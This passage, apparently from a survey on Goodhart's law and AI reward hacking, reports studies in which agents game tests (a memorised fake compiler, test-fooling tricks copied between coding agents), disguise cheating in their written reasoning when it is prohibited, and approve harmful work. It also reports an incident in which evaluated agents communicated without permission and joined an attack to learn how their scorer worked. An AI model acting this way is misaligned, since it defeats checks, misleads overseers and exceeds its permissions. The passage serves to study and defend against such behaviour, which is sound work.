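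Greater capability sometimes improved behaviour. In one version of the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a pilot for surviving as long as possible while firing few shots, and measured success by the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better and generally improved both the reward and the score.

More recent evidence from programming is also mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Almost all the models did very well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one.

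Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but this probably overstates how much the weaker models were gaming the tests. A weak programmer can honestly write features that fail to work together, which produces the same gap as gaming does. There were also clear cases of gaming, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Optimising harder with the same model did not remove the gap. Letting agents search for longer sometimes made the worst cases worse. The gap also grew with task size. Near the upper end of the results, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

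Reward hacking may depend more on how developers train a model than on its general ability. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks with no recorded exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had an exploit rate of 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, which had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between different models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. It also found that more models tended to cheat on harder tasks.

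A low rate of visible gaming may not last. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that models trained on a flawed reward learned to predict what the evaluator would accept before they began gaming it regularly. This ability remained when a reward for correct work suppressed the gaming, and it adapted when the evaluator changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models too weak to manipulate their evaluators deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

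The simplest explanation for these mixed results is that a more capable learner has more ways to raise its score, both good and bad. G is most at risk when the good ways are difficult or already used up.

Manheim expects simple agents in a group to fall victim to agents that can model them more accurately. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that speed adds to the danger, because learners may respond to one another before any human regulator can intervene. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that gaming can also spread from one coding agent to another.

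### Why a good correlation can break

Designers usually choose a metric because it has tracked G in the past, but past data cover only behaviour that agents or people have already tried. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that when people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a side road to keep a highway clear, so the data contain almost no examples of the behaviour that breaks this relationship. A learner that tries to maximise average speed searches for such behaviour.

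G can fall even when the metric is still positively correlated with it. In most of Pan and colleagues' settings, the metric and the true reward were still positively correlated after training, though less strongly than before. A positive correlation means only that higher scores usually go with better results, and the highest score may be an exception.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why G can rise and then fall. Suppose a team has ten hours to divide between deliveries and safety checks. Each hour of deliveries adds 2 to the metric and 1 to G, and each hour of checks adds 1 to the metric and 2 to G. The team starts idle and moves in the direction that raises the metric fastest, adding two hours of deliveries for every hour of checks.

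Once all ten hours are full, the metric is 16.7 and G is 13.3. The team can no longer raise both by filling more hours, so it can raise the metric only by replacing checks with deliveries. It ends up doing only deliveries, which raises the metric to 20 but lowers G to 10. If deliveries had been worth even slightly more than checks in G as well, replacing checks with deliveries would have raised both.

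*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, high reward corresponds to real quality, but later the model produces unfamiliar kinds of output whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

### When an imperfect metric still helps

The delivery team did better with a flawed metric than with none. G started at 0, peaked at 13.3 and ended at 10. The metric meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result reward hacking, though, because they use the term only when G ends up lower than under some baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving.

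They also prove that a metric can be safe to optimise if the new policy π stays close enough to the baseline policy π₀:

(G(π) − G(π₀)) / σ_G ≥ (1/r) × [ (M(π) − M(π₀)) / σ_M − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

Here r is the correlation between M and G under the baseline policy, and σ_M and σ_G are their standard deviations. χ² measures how much the new policy changes which situations arise and what the agent does in them, and it is 0 if neither changes.

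For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the metric improves by 0.4 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.25, G must improve by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the bound is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.25, so G might have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by penalising agents for moving too far from the baseline. In the traffic simulation, where scores are in thousands and closer to zero is better, the baseline scored −2.28. Training on average speed alone scored −57.38, and adding the penalty raised this to −1.15. Training directly on the true reward scored −0.93, so training on the flawed metric with the penalty achieved 84% of the improvement over the baseline that the true reward gave. In a pandemic simulation, the same method achieved only 11%. These results use the best penalty strength the researchers tried, and a designer who cannot observe G would find it harder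 to choose one.

The guarantee requires the metric to be positively correlated with G under the baseline policy. The baseline must also be acceptable, since the new policy will resemble it, and the new policy can do only things the baseline sometimes does. If no baseline driver ever stops on the side road, the theorem does not cover a policy under which drivers stop there.

A policy can cause harm even when each of its actions looks normal. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the baseline eventually took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. χ² therefore has to include the situations that arise as well as the actions.

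Small changes also add up across a group. If ten agents act independently and each changes its behaviour by a χ² of 0.1, the χ² for their joint behaviour in a single round is 1.1¹⁰ − 1, or about 1.6. If r is 0.8, the metric has to rise by more than 0.76 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in G, compared with 0.19 for one agent.

Limiting how hard each agent optimises can prevent accidental damage, but Manheim warns that it is not an effective defence against agents that set out to exploit others. For instance, a pricing agent limited in this way may still lose money to an unlimited rival that has learned how the first agent sets its prices.

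## What happened when groups of AI agents were scored

Most of the gaming described so far came from single learners. Studies published in 2026 looked at groups of language-model agents that share code, divide up work and review one another's results. In these groups, a flawed score can change the behaviour of agents that never trained on it.

### A test suite that programs could fool

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, researchers at Meta trained four small language models to solve difficult programming problems. Two evaluators checked each program. The first ran the program in the same environment as the tests, so a program could make the tests report a pass even if its answers were wrong. The second ran the program separately from the tests and compared its answers with the correct ones.

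Only the first evaluator counted towards the reward. A pass was worth 4 points, and a properly formatted answer earned up to 1 more. The second evaluator was a held-out measure, which the researchers used to check the models but never to train them.

Before this reward training, the models were trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned ways of fooling the tests and described them as misbehaviour. The documents imitated technical material that a model might encounter in ordinary training. The prompts in the reward training did not mention cheating. Even so, the first score rose in all four models over 500 training steps, while the second stayed low.

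The models learned this behaviour in training, and they needed both the knowledge from the documents and the reward training. Versions that had only one of these rarely passed even the first evaluator.

The second evaluator could also be fooled. It blocked three known ways of fooling the tests, but it did not block programs written to fit the particular test cases. The two Qwen models passed it some of the time, mainly with such programs.

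The researchers counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it passed the first evaluator, failed the second and contained code for one of the three known tricks. They added the third condition because an honest program might fail the second evaluator for an unrelated reason. When they checked 400 confirmed hacks by hand, all were genuine. The count leaves out any trick not on the list, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

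In another version of the experiment, the prompt described the tricks, and the researchers varied whether it encouraged or prohibited them. Prohibiting them delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. It also made the cheating harder to see, because the two Qwen models then hid or disguised nearly all of it in their written reasoning. One of them could still identify the tricks as cheating when asked about them in general, but it often described them as a way to prevent cheating when asked about using them itself.

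### How the habit spread

The researchers then used two of the trained models as teammates for 14 other language models. Each of the 14 saw three, five or ten programs that a trained model had written for different problems, with a note that all of them had passed the automated grader. It then had to solve a new problem. The table gives results for six of the 14 models when the examples came from a trained Qwen model.

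| Model | Confirmed hacks, 3 examples | Confirmed hacks, 10 examples | Hacked after a failed first attempt, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

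With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 fooled the tests in about 85% of its programs, and GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. Most of the smaller models also stayed close to zero, but they may have been unable to reproduce the trick. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.5, which is a much stronger programmer.

The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model that failed a problem at first saw the error messages and could try again for up to eight rounds. It gives the percentage of those problems on which the model then produced at least one hack. Problems on which a model cheated successfully at the first attempt are excluded, so the last column is not directly comparable with the others. Even so, GPT-5.5's percentage is much higher there than on first attempts, which alone would have suggested that it almost never hacks.

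The rates also depended on what the cheating looked like. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was only 18.6% with ten examples from a trained Gemma model, which used a different trick. The researchers suggest that the Qwen model's code resembled ordinary supporting files that a programmer might reuse, while the Gemma model's code had no obvious connection to the problem.

Some models that ignored code examples followed written advice. Llama 3.3 70B never adopted the Qwen model's trick after seeing ten code examples. But when the Qwen model wrote a plan for each problem and Llama had one attempt to carry it out, Llama produced hacks on 16% of the problems. The Qwen model had been trained only to write code, so its hacking carried over to planning, which it had not been trained to do.

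All this was copying within a task. The 14 models received no reward and their parameters did not change, but the flawed score influenced them because it determined which programs the team kept and labelled as successes. Correcting the reward afterwards would not remove the examples the first agent had left behind.

### When copying dies out

The researchers also tested whether the habit would outlast the agent that started it. They set up chains in which each later agent saw the previous agent's passing programs, so only the first agent saw the original examples.

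A short calculation shows what should happen while hacks are still rare. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs are hacks. An agent that sees k of these programs has a chance of about kx of seeing a hack. Let θ₁ be the probability that it produces a hack of its own after seeing one, and let u₀ be the probability that it passes without a hack when it has seen none. Only passing programs go on to the next agent, so the fraction of hacks among them becomes about kxθ₁/u₀. Each step therefore multiplies the fraction by

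R = kθ₁ / u₀.

The hacks spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For example, suppose an agent sees five programs and copies a hack 10% of the time when one of them contains it. If the agent otherwise passes 80% of the time, R is 5 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.6. If the problems are harder and it otherwise passes only 25% of the time, R is 2. R is higher in the second case because there are fewer honest programs to dilute the hacks, not because the agent is more willing to cheat.

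The experiments fit this account. On problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro usually solved no more than half the time, the estimated R for hacks justified in code comments was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3). Without such comments, R was below 1. The comments became more common and more persuasive as the code passed along the chain, although nobody had asked the agents to defend the hacks.

The researchers then mixed genuine solutions into the programs that could be passed on. They predicted that the hacks would start to die out when genuine solutions made up about 53% of those programs. The hacks persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%.

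### Assigning, combining and reviewing work

Scores also affect which agents get the work. In another experiment, a manager model assigned each problem to one of four programmers. It was instructed to get as many problems as possible solved correctly at low cost. It could see the programmers' costs, their earlier programs and their pass rates from the first evaluator.

Several manager models chose the cheating programmer more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model under the same conditions. Some still did when the researchers removed the cost information. The managers rewarded cheating with more work, though they did not cheat themselves. Giving the cheating programmer more work would also give other agents more hacked code to copy.

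Next, a model had to produce one final program from four candidates, one of which the cheating programmer had written. If an honest programmer's candidate had also passed the first evaluator, fewer than 1% of the final programs were hacks. If only the cheating programmer's candidate had passed, the results varied. When that candidate came from the trained Qwen model, nine of the 14 models never delivered a hack, but Claude Opus 4.7 delivered one 23% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35% of the time.

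All the programmers delivered fewer hacks when they had to check whether their own work really solved the problem, but most still delivered some. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks, and several reduced them to almost zero. However, telling reviewers that a program had passed all its tests made most of them more likely to accept a hack, so the flawed score also made review less effective.

Even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. This lowers productivity and also helps hacks spread, because fewer genuine solutions remain to dilute them. A reviewer multiplies R by the acceptance rate for hacks divided by the acceptance rate for other passing programs, so rejecting half of each leaves R unchanged. If R starts at 3.4, the reviewer has to accept hacks less than 29% as often as other passing programs to stop them from spreading.

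These experiments covered only Python problems and three known tricks, and the researchers deliberately gave the first agents the knowledge to cheat. The percentages therefore show how far the habit can spread once it exists, but are weak evidence of how often it arises in ordinary teams.

### Teams compared with single agents

A team can also do worse than its members even if none of them has learned to cheat. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents with single agents running on the same model. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 on 12 tasks, in each of which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

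In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The agents in the team played managers, specialists and interns who exchanged emails, while the single agent had to imagine a discussion among the same roles before writing. The researchers based each consultancy scenario on real enforcement action, usually against a company, in an area overseen by a US federal agency. In the other two tasks, software teams built a news recommendation system and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

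A panel of seven language models gave each proposal a business score and an ethics score, both from 1 to 7. The ethics score measured how well the proposal followed Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The researchers needed both scores because an agent that does nothing would look perfectly ethical.

In one scenario, a bank earned most from poorer customers who kept extending their loans. According to Shen and colleagues, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on a rescaled range of 0 to 1. It refused to target these customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas, repeatedly refinancing their loans, and preparing paperwork to defend the plan against regulators.

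Across the ten consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale. About 22% of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received very high ethics scores. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

The language models that graded the proposals could have given higher scores for cautious language, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters judged what would happen if the client followed each proposal, without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, compared with the language models' 0.42 and 0.85 for the same proposals. The human ratings support the finding, though the gap is somewhat smaller. The raters were not ethics experts, and only one person rated each proposal, so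 the ratings don't show how much they would have agreed with each other.

One criterion for the business score was whether a proposal dealt with the client's problem instead of switching to a more ethical one. An agent that offered the bank a fairer plan would therefore lose points for it, so some of the conflict between the two scores comes from how the researchers measured them. This does not explain the gap in ethics, but it makes the teams' business advantage harder to interpret.

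Scores on the software tasks did not depend on graders' opinions. The news system had to recommend 50 articles that would attract many views while keeping misinformation within a 5% limit, and the researchers had given false articles more views on average. In one pair of runs, both systems exceeded the limit. The single agent's system attracted 2.7 million views, with misinformation making up 20% of its recommendations, while the team's attracted 4.1 million views with 88% misinformation.

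### Why the teams did worse

The team's documentation for that news system listed reducing misinformation as a goal. A different agent had written the ranking code, which ranked articles higher if they seemed more likely to be false. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to spread misinformation, but no agent was responsible for noticing that the two contradicted each other.

Based on the teams' records, Shen and colleagues identify splitting up the task as one main cause. A single agent is given the whole problem, but in a team a manager divides the work, and any requirement missing from an agent's instructions tends to get lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, just did those jobs.

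Agents focused on the business goal ignored emails from agents that raised concerns, and later stopped writing to them. Some of the other agents added warnings or compliance measures to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it.

In the software teams, reviewers approved work too readily. One agent wrote a script that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method but approved the script without mentioning the difference. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests, which would not reveal a conflict between two agents' work.

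These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by changing one cause at a time. They did vary the consultancy's structure, size and roles across 90 teams, and none of these changes affected the gap much.

The choice of model made a large difference. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
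|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| **News** | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| **Sepsis** | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. It stayed the same in the news task, where the newer model improved the ethics of teams and single agents equally. OpenAI's models did not show a consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5 mini were less effective than single agents, partly because the teams often failed to send emails in the right format.

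So an agent's good score sometimes, but not always, carries over to a team of its copies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the same point about safety in general, warning that a group may not have the properties of its members.

This experiment shows that a metric can mislead the person choosing between systems. Unlike the Meta experiment, it does not show that optimising a metric corrupts agents, because nobody trained these teams on the business score. They also had no examples of cheating to copy and were only pursuing the goal in their instructions. A designer who compared only the business scores would have picked the teams, and testing the ethics of a single agent would have given no warning of what the teams would propose.

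### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation communicated with each other without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, focused on one week of activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

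METR observed agents pursuing a passing score during a task. Training may have contributed to this behaviour, but METR did not examine how it had developed. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary that OpenAI has described similar unauthorised communication during training since May.

Many of the agents could not have passed honestly, because mistakes in the evaluation made their tasks impossible. The agents also put a great deal of effort into getting around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not include. They had read about it in a published description of the test and assumed that it applied to them.

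## Testing a metric before and during training

The Meta researchers had a second evaluator to check the first, and the consultancy experiment had human raters to check the language-model graders. A designer with only one metric has nothing to compare it with. A designer or an outside reviewer can follow the steps below, each of which catches different problems.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
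|---|---|---|
| **1. Compare behaviours whose order is clear** | Pairs that the metric ranks wrongly | Problems with behaviours nobody listed |
| **2. Score deliberately bad behaviours** | Whether idleness or exploitation pays | Whether learners would discover them |
| **3. Change units, weights and group size** | Whether the ranking depends on arbitrary choices | Which weights are right |
| **4. Track held-out measures in training** | When the metric and other evidence part | Failures that all the measures miss |
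| **5. Test with unfamiliar partners** | Whether good behaviour depends on familiar company | Behaviour with partners unlike those in the test |
| **6. Ask the people affected** | Whether they accept the results | Whether outvoted or absent people get a fair deal |

### A worked audit

Suppose four companies share a warehouse, and each owns one robot that packs its orders. The operator proposes to score the group by

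M = average orders per hour among working robots + 10 × equality,

where equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the same robots' orders.

Before calculating scores, the operator lists some possible behaviours, including bad ones, and writes down the pairs whose order is not in doubt. The table also gives scores for a revised metric, explained below.

| Behaviour | Orders per hour | Original metric | Revised metric |
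|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing the aisles** | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 17.8 | 7.8 |
| **Three robots trap the fourth** | 11, 11, 11, 0 | 21.0 | 4.1 |
| **One fast robot** | 12, 5, 5, 5 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| **Everyone slow** | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| **One robot takes all the work** | 24, 0, 0, 0 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| **Everyone idle** | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Undefined | 0 |

Sharing should rank above trapping because it has a higher sum, product and minimum. "One fast robot" should rank above "everyone slow" because it is better for one owner and worse for none. For the same reason, every other behaviour should rank above idleness. The operator leaves out the comparison between "everyone slow" and "one robot takes all the work" because reasonable people could disagree about it, as the second has a higher total but a lower minimum.

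The original metric fails all three checks. It ranks trapping first because the trapped robot no longer counts as working. It ranks "everyone slow" above "one fast robot" because the loss of equality outweighs the extra orders. When all the robots are idle, the equality formula divides zero by zero. If the software treats this as perfect equality, idleness scores 10 and beats "one robot takes all the work".

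Next, the operator varies the weights and units. No fixed weight on equality is safe for every group, because when one robot improves and the others stay the same, the score rises only if the weight is below a third of the group's new total. For "one fast robot" to beat "everyone slow", the weight must be below 9, so reducing it from 10 to 8 is enough. But if the robots are slower, and one improves from 1 order an hour to 6 while the others stay at 1, the weight must be below 3. The choice of units matters too. With the weight at 10, counting orders per eight-hour day instead of per hour reverses the ranking, and "one fast robot" wins by 62.1 to 50, although the robots have not changed.

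The revised metric is half the average plus half the minimum, counting all four owners whether or not their robots are working. It passes every check, and changing the unit from hours to days multiplies all the scores by eight without changing their order. However, the score depends on the number of robots. If each robot's output is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 10, the expected score is 7.4 for four robots and about 7.05 for forty, because the minimum is usually lower in a larger group. The operator should therefore compare only groups of the same size.

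The revised metric could still reward a robot that splits one order into two or blocks the aisles for human staff, because neither behaviour was on the list. The operator can look for more behaviours to add to the list by training a few learners on the metric in a simulator and watching what they do.

### Visible and held-out tests

Once training starts, the designer needs evidence from tests that the learners do not train on. SpecBench, the programming benchmark by Zhao and colleagues introduced earlier, shows how to design such tests. For a database, its visible tests check operations such as joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them in a single query without adding any new requirements. A reference program passes both sets, so the held-out tests are achievable.

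One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each operation, and the pieces could not pass information to one another. A similar design for a group would train each agent on its own part of the work and hold out the tests that check whether the parts work together.

The fake compiler that had memorised its test inputs passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the fake because it compared only scores on the visible tests.

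Adding more visible tests does not reliably narrow the gap between visible and held-out results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler. They suggest that richer tests help if the agent can already do the work and only lacks the right signal.

Held-out tests also need to differ enough from the training material. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that language models trained on a benchmark's training questions scored almost as well on its test questions as models trained directly on those test questions. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model will cope with unfamiliar problems. The same methods struggled when the researchers changed the difficulty or type of question.

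The agents must not be able to access the held-out measure. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the final grader runs outside the agents' environment and recalculates the answers on hidden data. Tightening the environment, for example by removing files the agents did not need, cut exploits from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

During training, the designer should record the metric and the held-out measures at regular intervals and investigate if the metric keeps rising while a held-out measure stalls or falls. In the orchard, the fall in peace would have been a reason to investigate.

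A held-out measure gradually becomes less reliable as the designer uses it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, but each measurement includes some random error. The version with the highest score will, on average, appear about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. The designer therefore needs to do a final check with another measure that was not used to choose the version.

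### Evaluator stress tests

A held-out measure requires a second way of judging success, which may be expensive. An evaluator stress test instead changes something that should not matter, such as the layout of a report, and checks whether the score changes. If the score changes, learners may be able to raise it without doing better work.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) applies this approach to reinforcement learning and language models. An earlier version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), describes the reinforcement-learning experiments in detail. The experiments covered five learning algorithms and 15 environments, including video games and simulated robots. Six automatic detectors checked for different signs of gaming. One tracked the correlation between the reward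 and the true objective over 50 steps and raised an alarm if it fell more than 0.5 below its expected level.

Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes by hand. About 78% of the episodes that the detectors flagged were real cases of gaming, and the detectors found about 82% of all the real cases. The 78% figure would be lower in a system where gaming is rarer. If a fifth of the labelled episodes involved gaming, the detectors wrongly flagged 5.6% of the honest ones. At the same error rates, if 1% of episodes involved gaming, only about 13% of the flagged episodes would be real cases.

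Countermeasures reduced gaming by up to 55% in controlled tests but lowered performance by about 9%. Shihab and colleagues warn that this trade-off is harder in practice, because conditions change and agents may adapt to the detectors.

The correlation detector also needs a measurement of the true objective, G, at every step. Five experts defined the true objectives by reaching agreement over three rounds of discussion. A designer who could measure G at every step might do better to train on it directly. The method is more useful when the designer can measure G in a simulator but not in the real system.

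### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can become so used to each other that they do badly with other agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced a test for this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. The agents train in a game, then play the same game with "background" agents they did not train with. The researchers train these background agents in advance to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning only if others clean.

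There are three kinds of test:

- **Resident:** the tested agents are in the majority, and a few strangers join them.
- **Visitor:** the tested agents are in the minority and have to fit in with the strangers.
- **Universalisation:** copies of one tested agent fill every place, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

The last test penalises teams that divide the work. Suppose that in Cleanup, two agents always clean and three always eat apples. Five copies of an eater would leave the water dirty, so no apples would grow, and five copies of a cleaner would never eat any.

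The other tests also penalise specialists, because the method draws each player independently from the trained group. Drawing five players from this team produces a group with no cleaners about 8% of the time. This is a fair test for self-driving cars, whose makers do not know how many will share a road. It is less relevant to a company that always uses the same five agents together.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on more than 80 scenarios in 21 games. They trained one version of each algorithm on individual rewards and, except in zero-sum games, another on the group's shared reward. In a stag hunt and in a version of the concert game, two of the shared-reward versions did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but with strangers they scored closer to random play. These two versions had met only cooperative partners in training, so defectors could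 exploit them.

The shared-reward agents also did worse overall, except in Cleanup, where only they did significantly better than random play. A designer therefore cannot assume that either kind of training will carry over to new partners.

The main Melting Pot score is the average return of the tested agents, so it leaves out any harm they do to the unfamiliar agents they play with. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring these strangers' average return and how equally they share it. Shared-reward agents usually benefited the strangers more than other agents did. In a game of chicken, they greatly increased the strangers' average return, but the strangers shared it slightly less equally.

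The unfamiliar partners in Kwon and colleagues' Cleanup experiment came from Melting Pot and included free-riders and agents that took turns cleaning. Training agents for both total reward and equality gave a slightly better average result than training them directly on the test scenarios, possibly because it taught them to take turns.

### What the contests rewarded

Researchers later expanded the suite in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) and used it for a public contest in 2023. In *Melting Pot Contest* (2024), Trivedi, Khan and colleagues report that eight of the 23 final teams beat the best existing baseline on 51 held-out scenarios. Some of the successful teams used hand-written rules instead of learning.

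For ten days before the final, the teams could revise their agents after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51 test scenarios. They could not see the other players' code, but they could still learn something about almost a quarter of the final test from repeated scores.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined what the winning scores measured. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions. The researchers estimated the probability that each entry had each of seven abilities, along with its "base chance" of success when a scenario did not require an ability. Their model predicts a score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each ability. If the scenario requires the ability, the number is the estimated probability that the entry has that ability. Otherwise, it is the entry's base chance.

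For example, suppose entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.4, while entry B has 0.85 and 0.8. In scenarios that require none of the seven abilities, A's predicted score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70, and B's is 0.85⁷, or 0.32. In scenarios that require only reciprocity, A's is 0.29 and B's is 0.30. Although B is twice as good at reciprocity, A scores much higher overall unless almost every scenario requires it.

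The real results showed a similar pattern. Top entries had higher base chances, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner used behaviour hand-written for each game. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation did not help.

This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Few scenarios required some of the abilities, and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly and did not allow for differences between the games. Still, the conclusion gives designers a reason to break down a contest score by what each scenario requires before treating it as a measure of cooperation.

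A 2024 contest for language-model agents also separated development scenarios from held-out ones. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), the agents were far from cooperating reliably in new situations, particularly those that required persuasion or enforcing norms.

### Asking the people affected

All these tests rely on experts to decide what counts as success. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried letting the people affected decide by voting. Groups of four received unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

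Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 2, while the other three have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 14 coins to 22.4. The researchers compared their AI's rule with three rules of the following kinds:

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| **In proportion to coins contributed** | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| **In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed** | 1.4 | 7.0 |

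The researchers first trained simulated players to contribute and vote as people did. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. When new human players tried the AI's rule and one other rule, the AI's rule won each contest, with about 57% to 66% of the votes. It mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, and returned almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half.

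The main objection is that a system trained to win votes may learn to court voters. In the example, a rule that split the whole fund among the three poorer players would pay them 7.5 coins each and might win three of the four votes, however much the richer player had contributed. A rule could also pay little for most of the game and a lot just before the vote. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority may mistreat a minority. Reporting each group's votes separately would make this easier to notice but would not help people who had no vote.

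In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues trained an AI to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. They then wrote a simpler rule based on what the AI had learned, which worked about as well as the AI's policy and which the players liked more. People's approval can therefore depend on something the training objective leaves out, which is a good reason to use votes as a held-out measure.

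### Stopping early

If a held-out measure starts to fall, the designer can stop training and return to an earlier version. For example, the team that divided ten hours between deliveries and safety checks should have stopped training once all ten hours were in use.

A designer who cannot observe G needs another way to decide when to stop training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes stopping when further progress on the metric could reduce G, given a limit on how much the two can differ. This rule may stop training too soon. Suppose an hour of deliveries is actually worth 2 and an hour of checks 1.5. Stopping when the hours are full gives a G of 18.3, while switching entirely to deliveries would have given 20.

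The main objection is that the designer has to know the limit in advance. If it is too generous, training stops when it could safely continue, and if it is too strict, the guarantee fails. Stopping early also cannot help if the learners game the metric from the start.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

The designer can also penalise learners for departing from behaviour that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic experiment showed that this can preserve much of the benefit of an imperfect metric. However, the penalty also discourages good behaviour that nobody has tried before.

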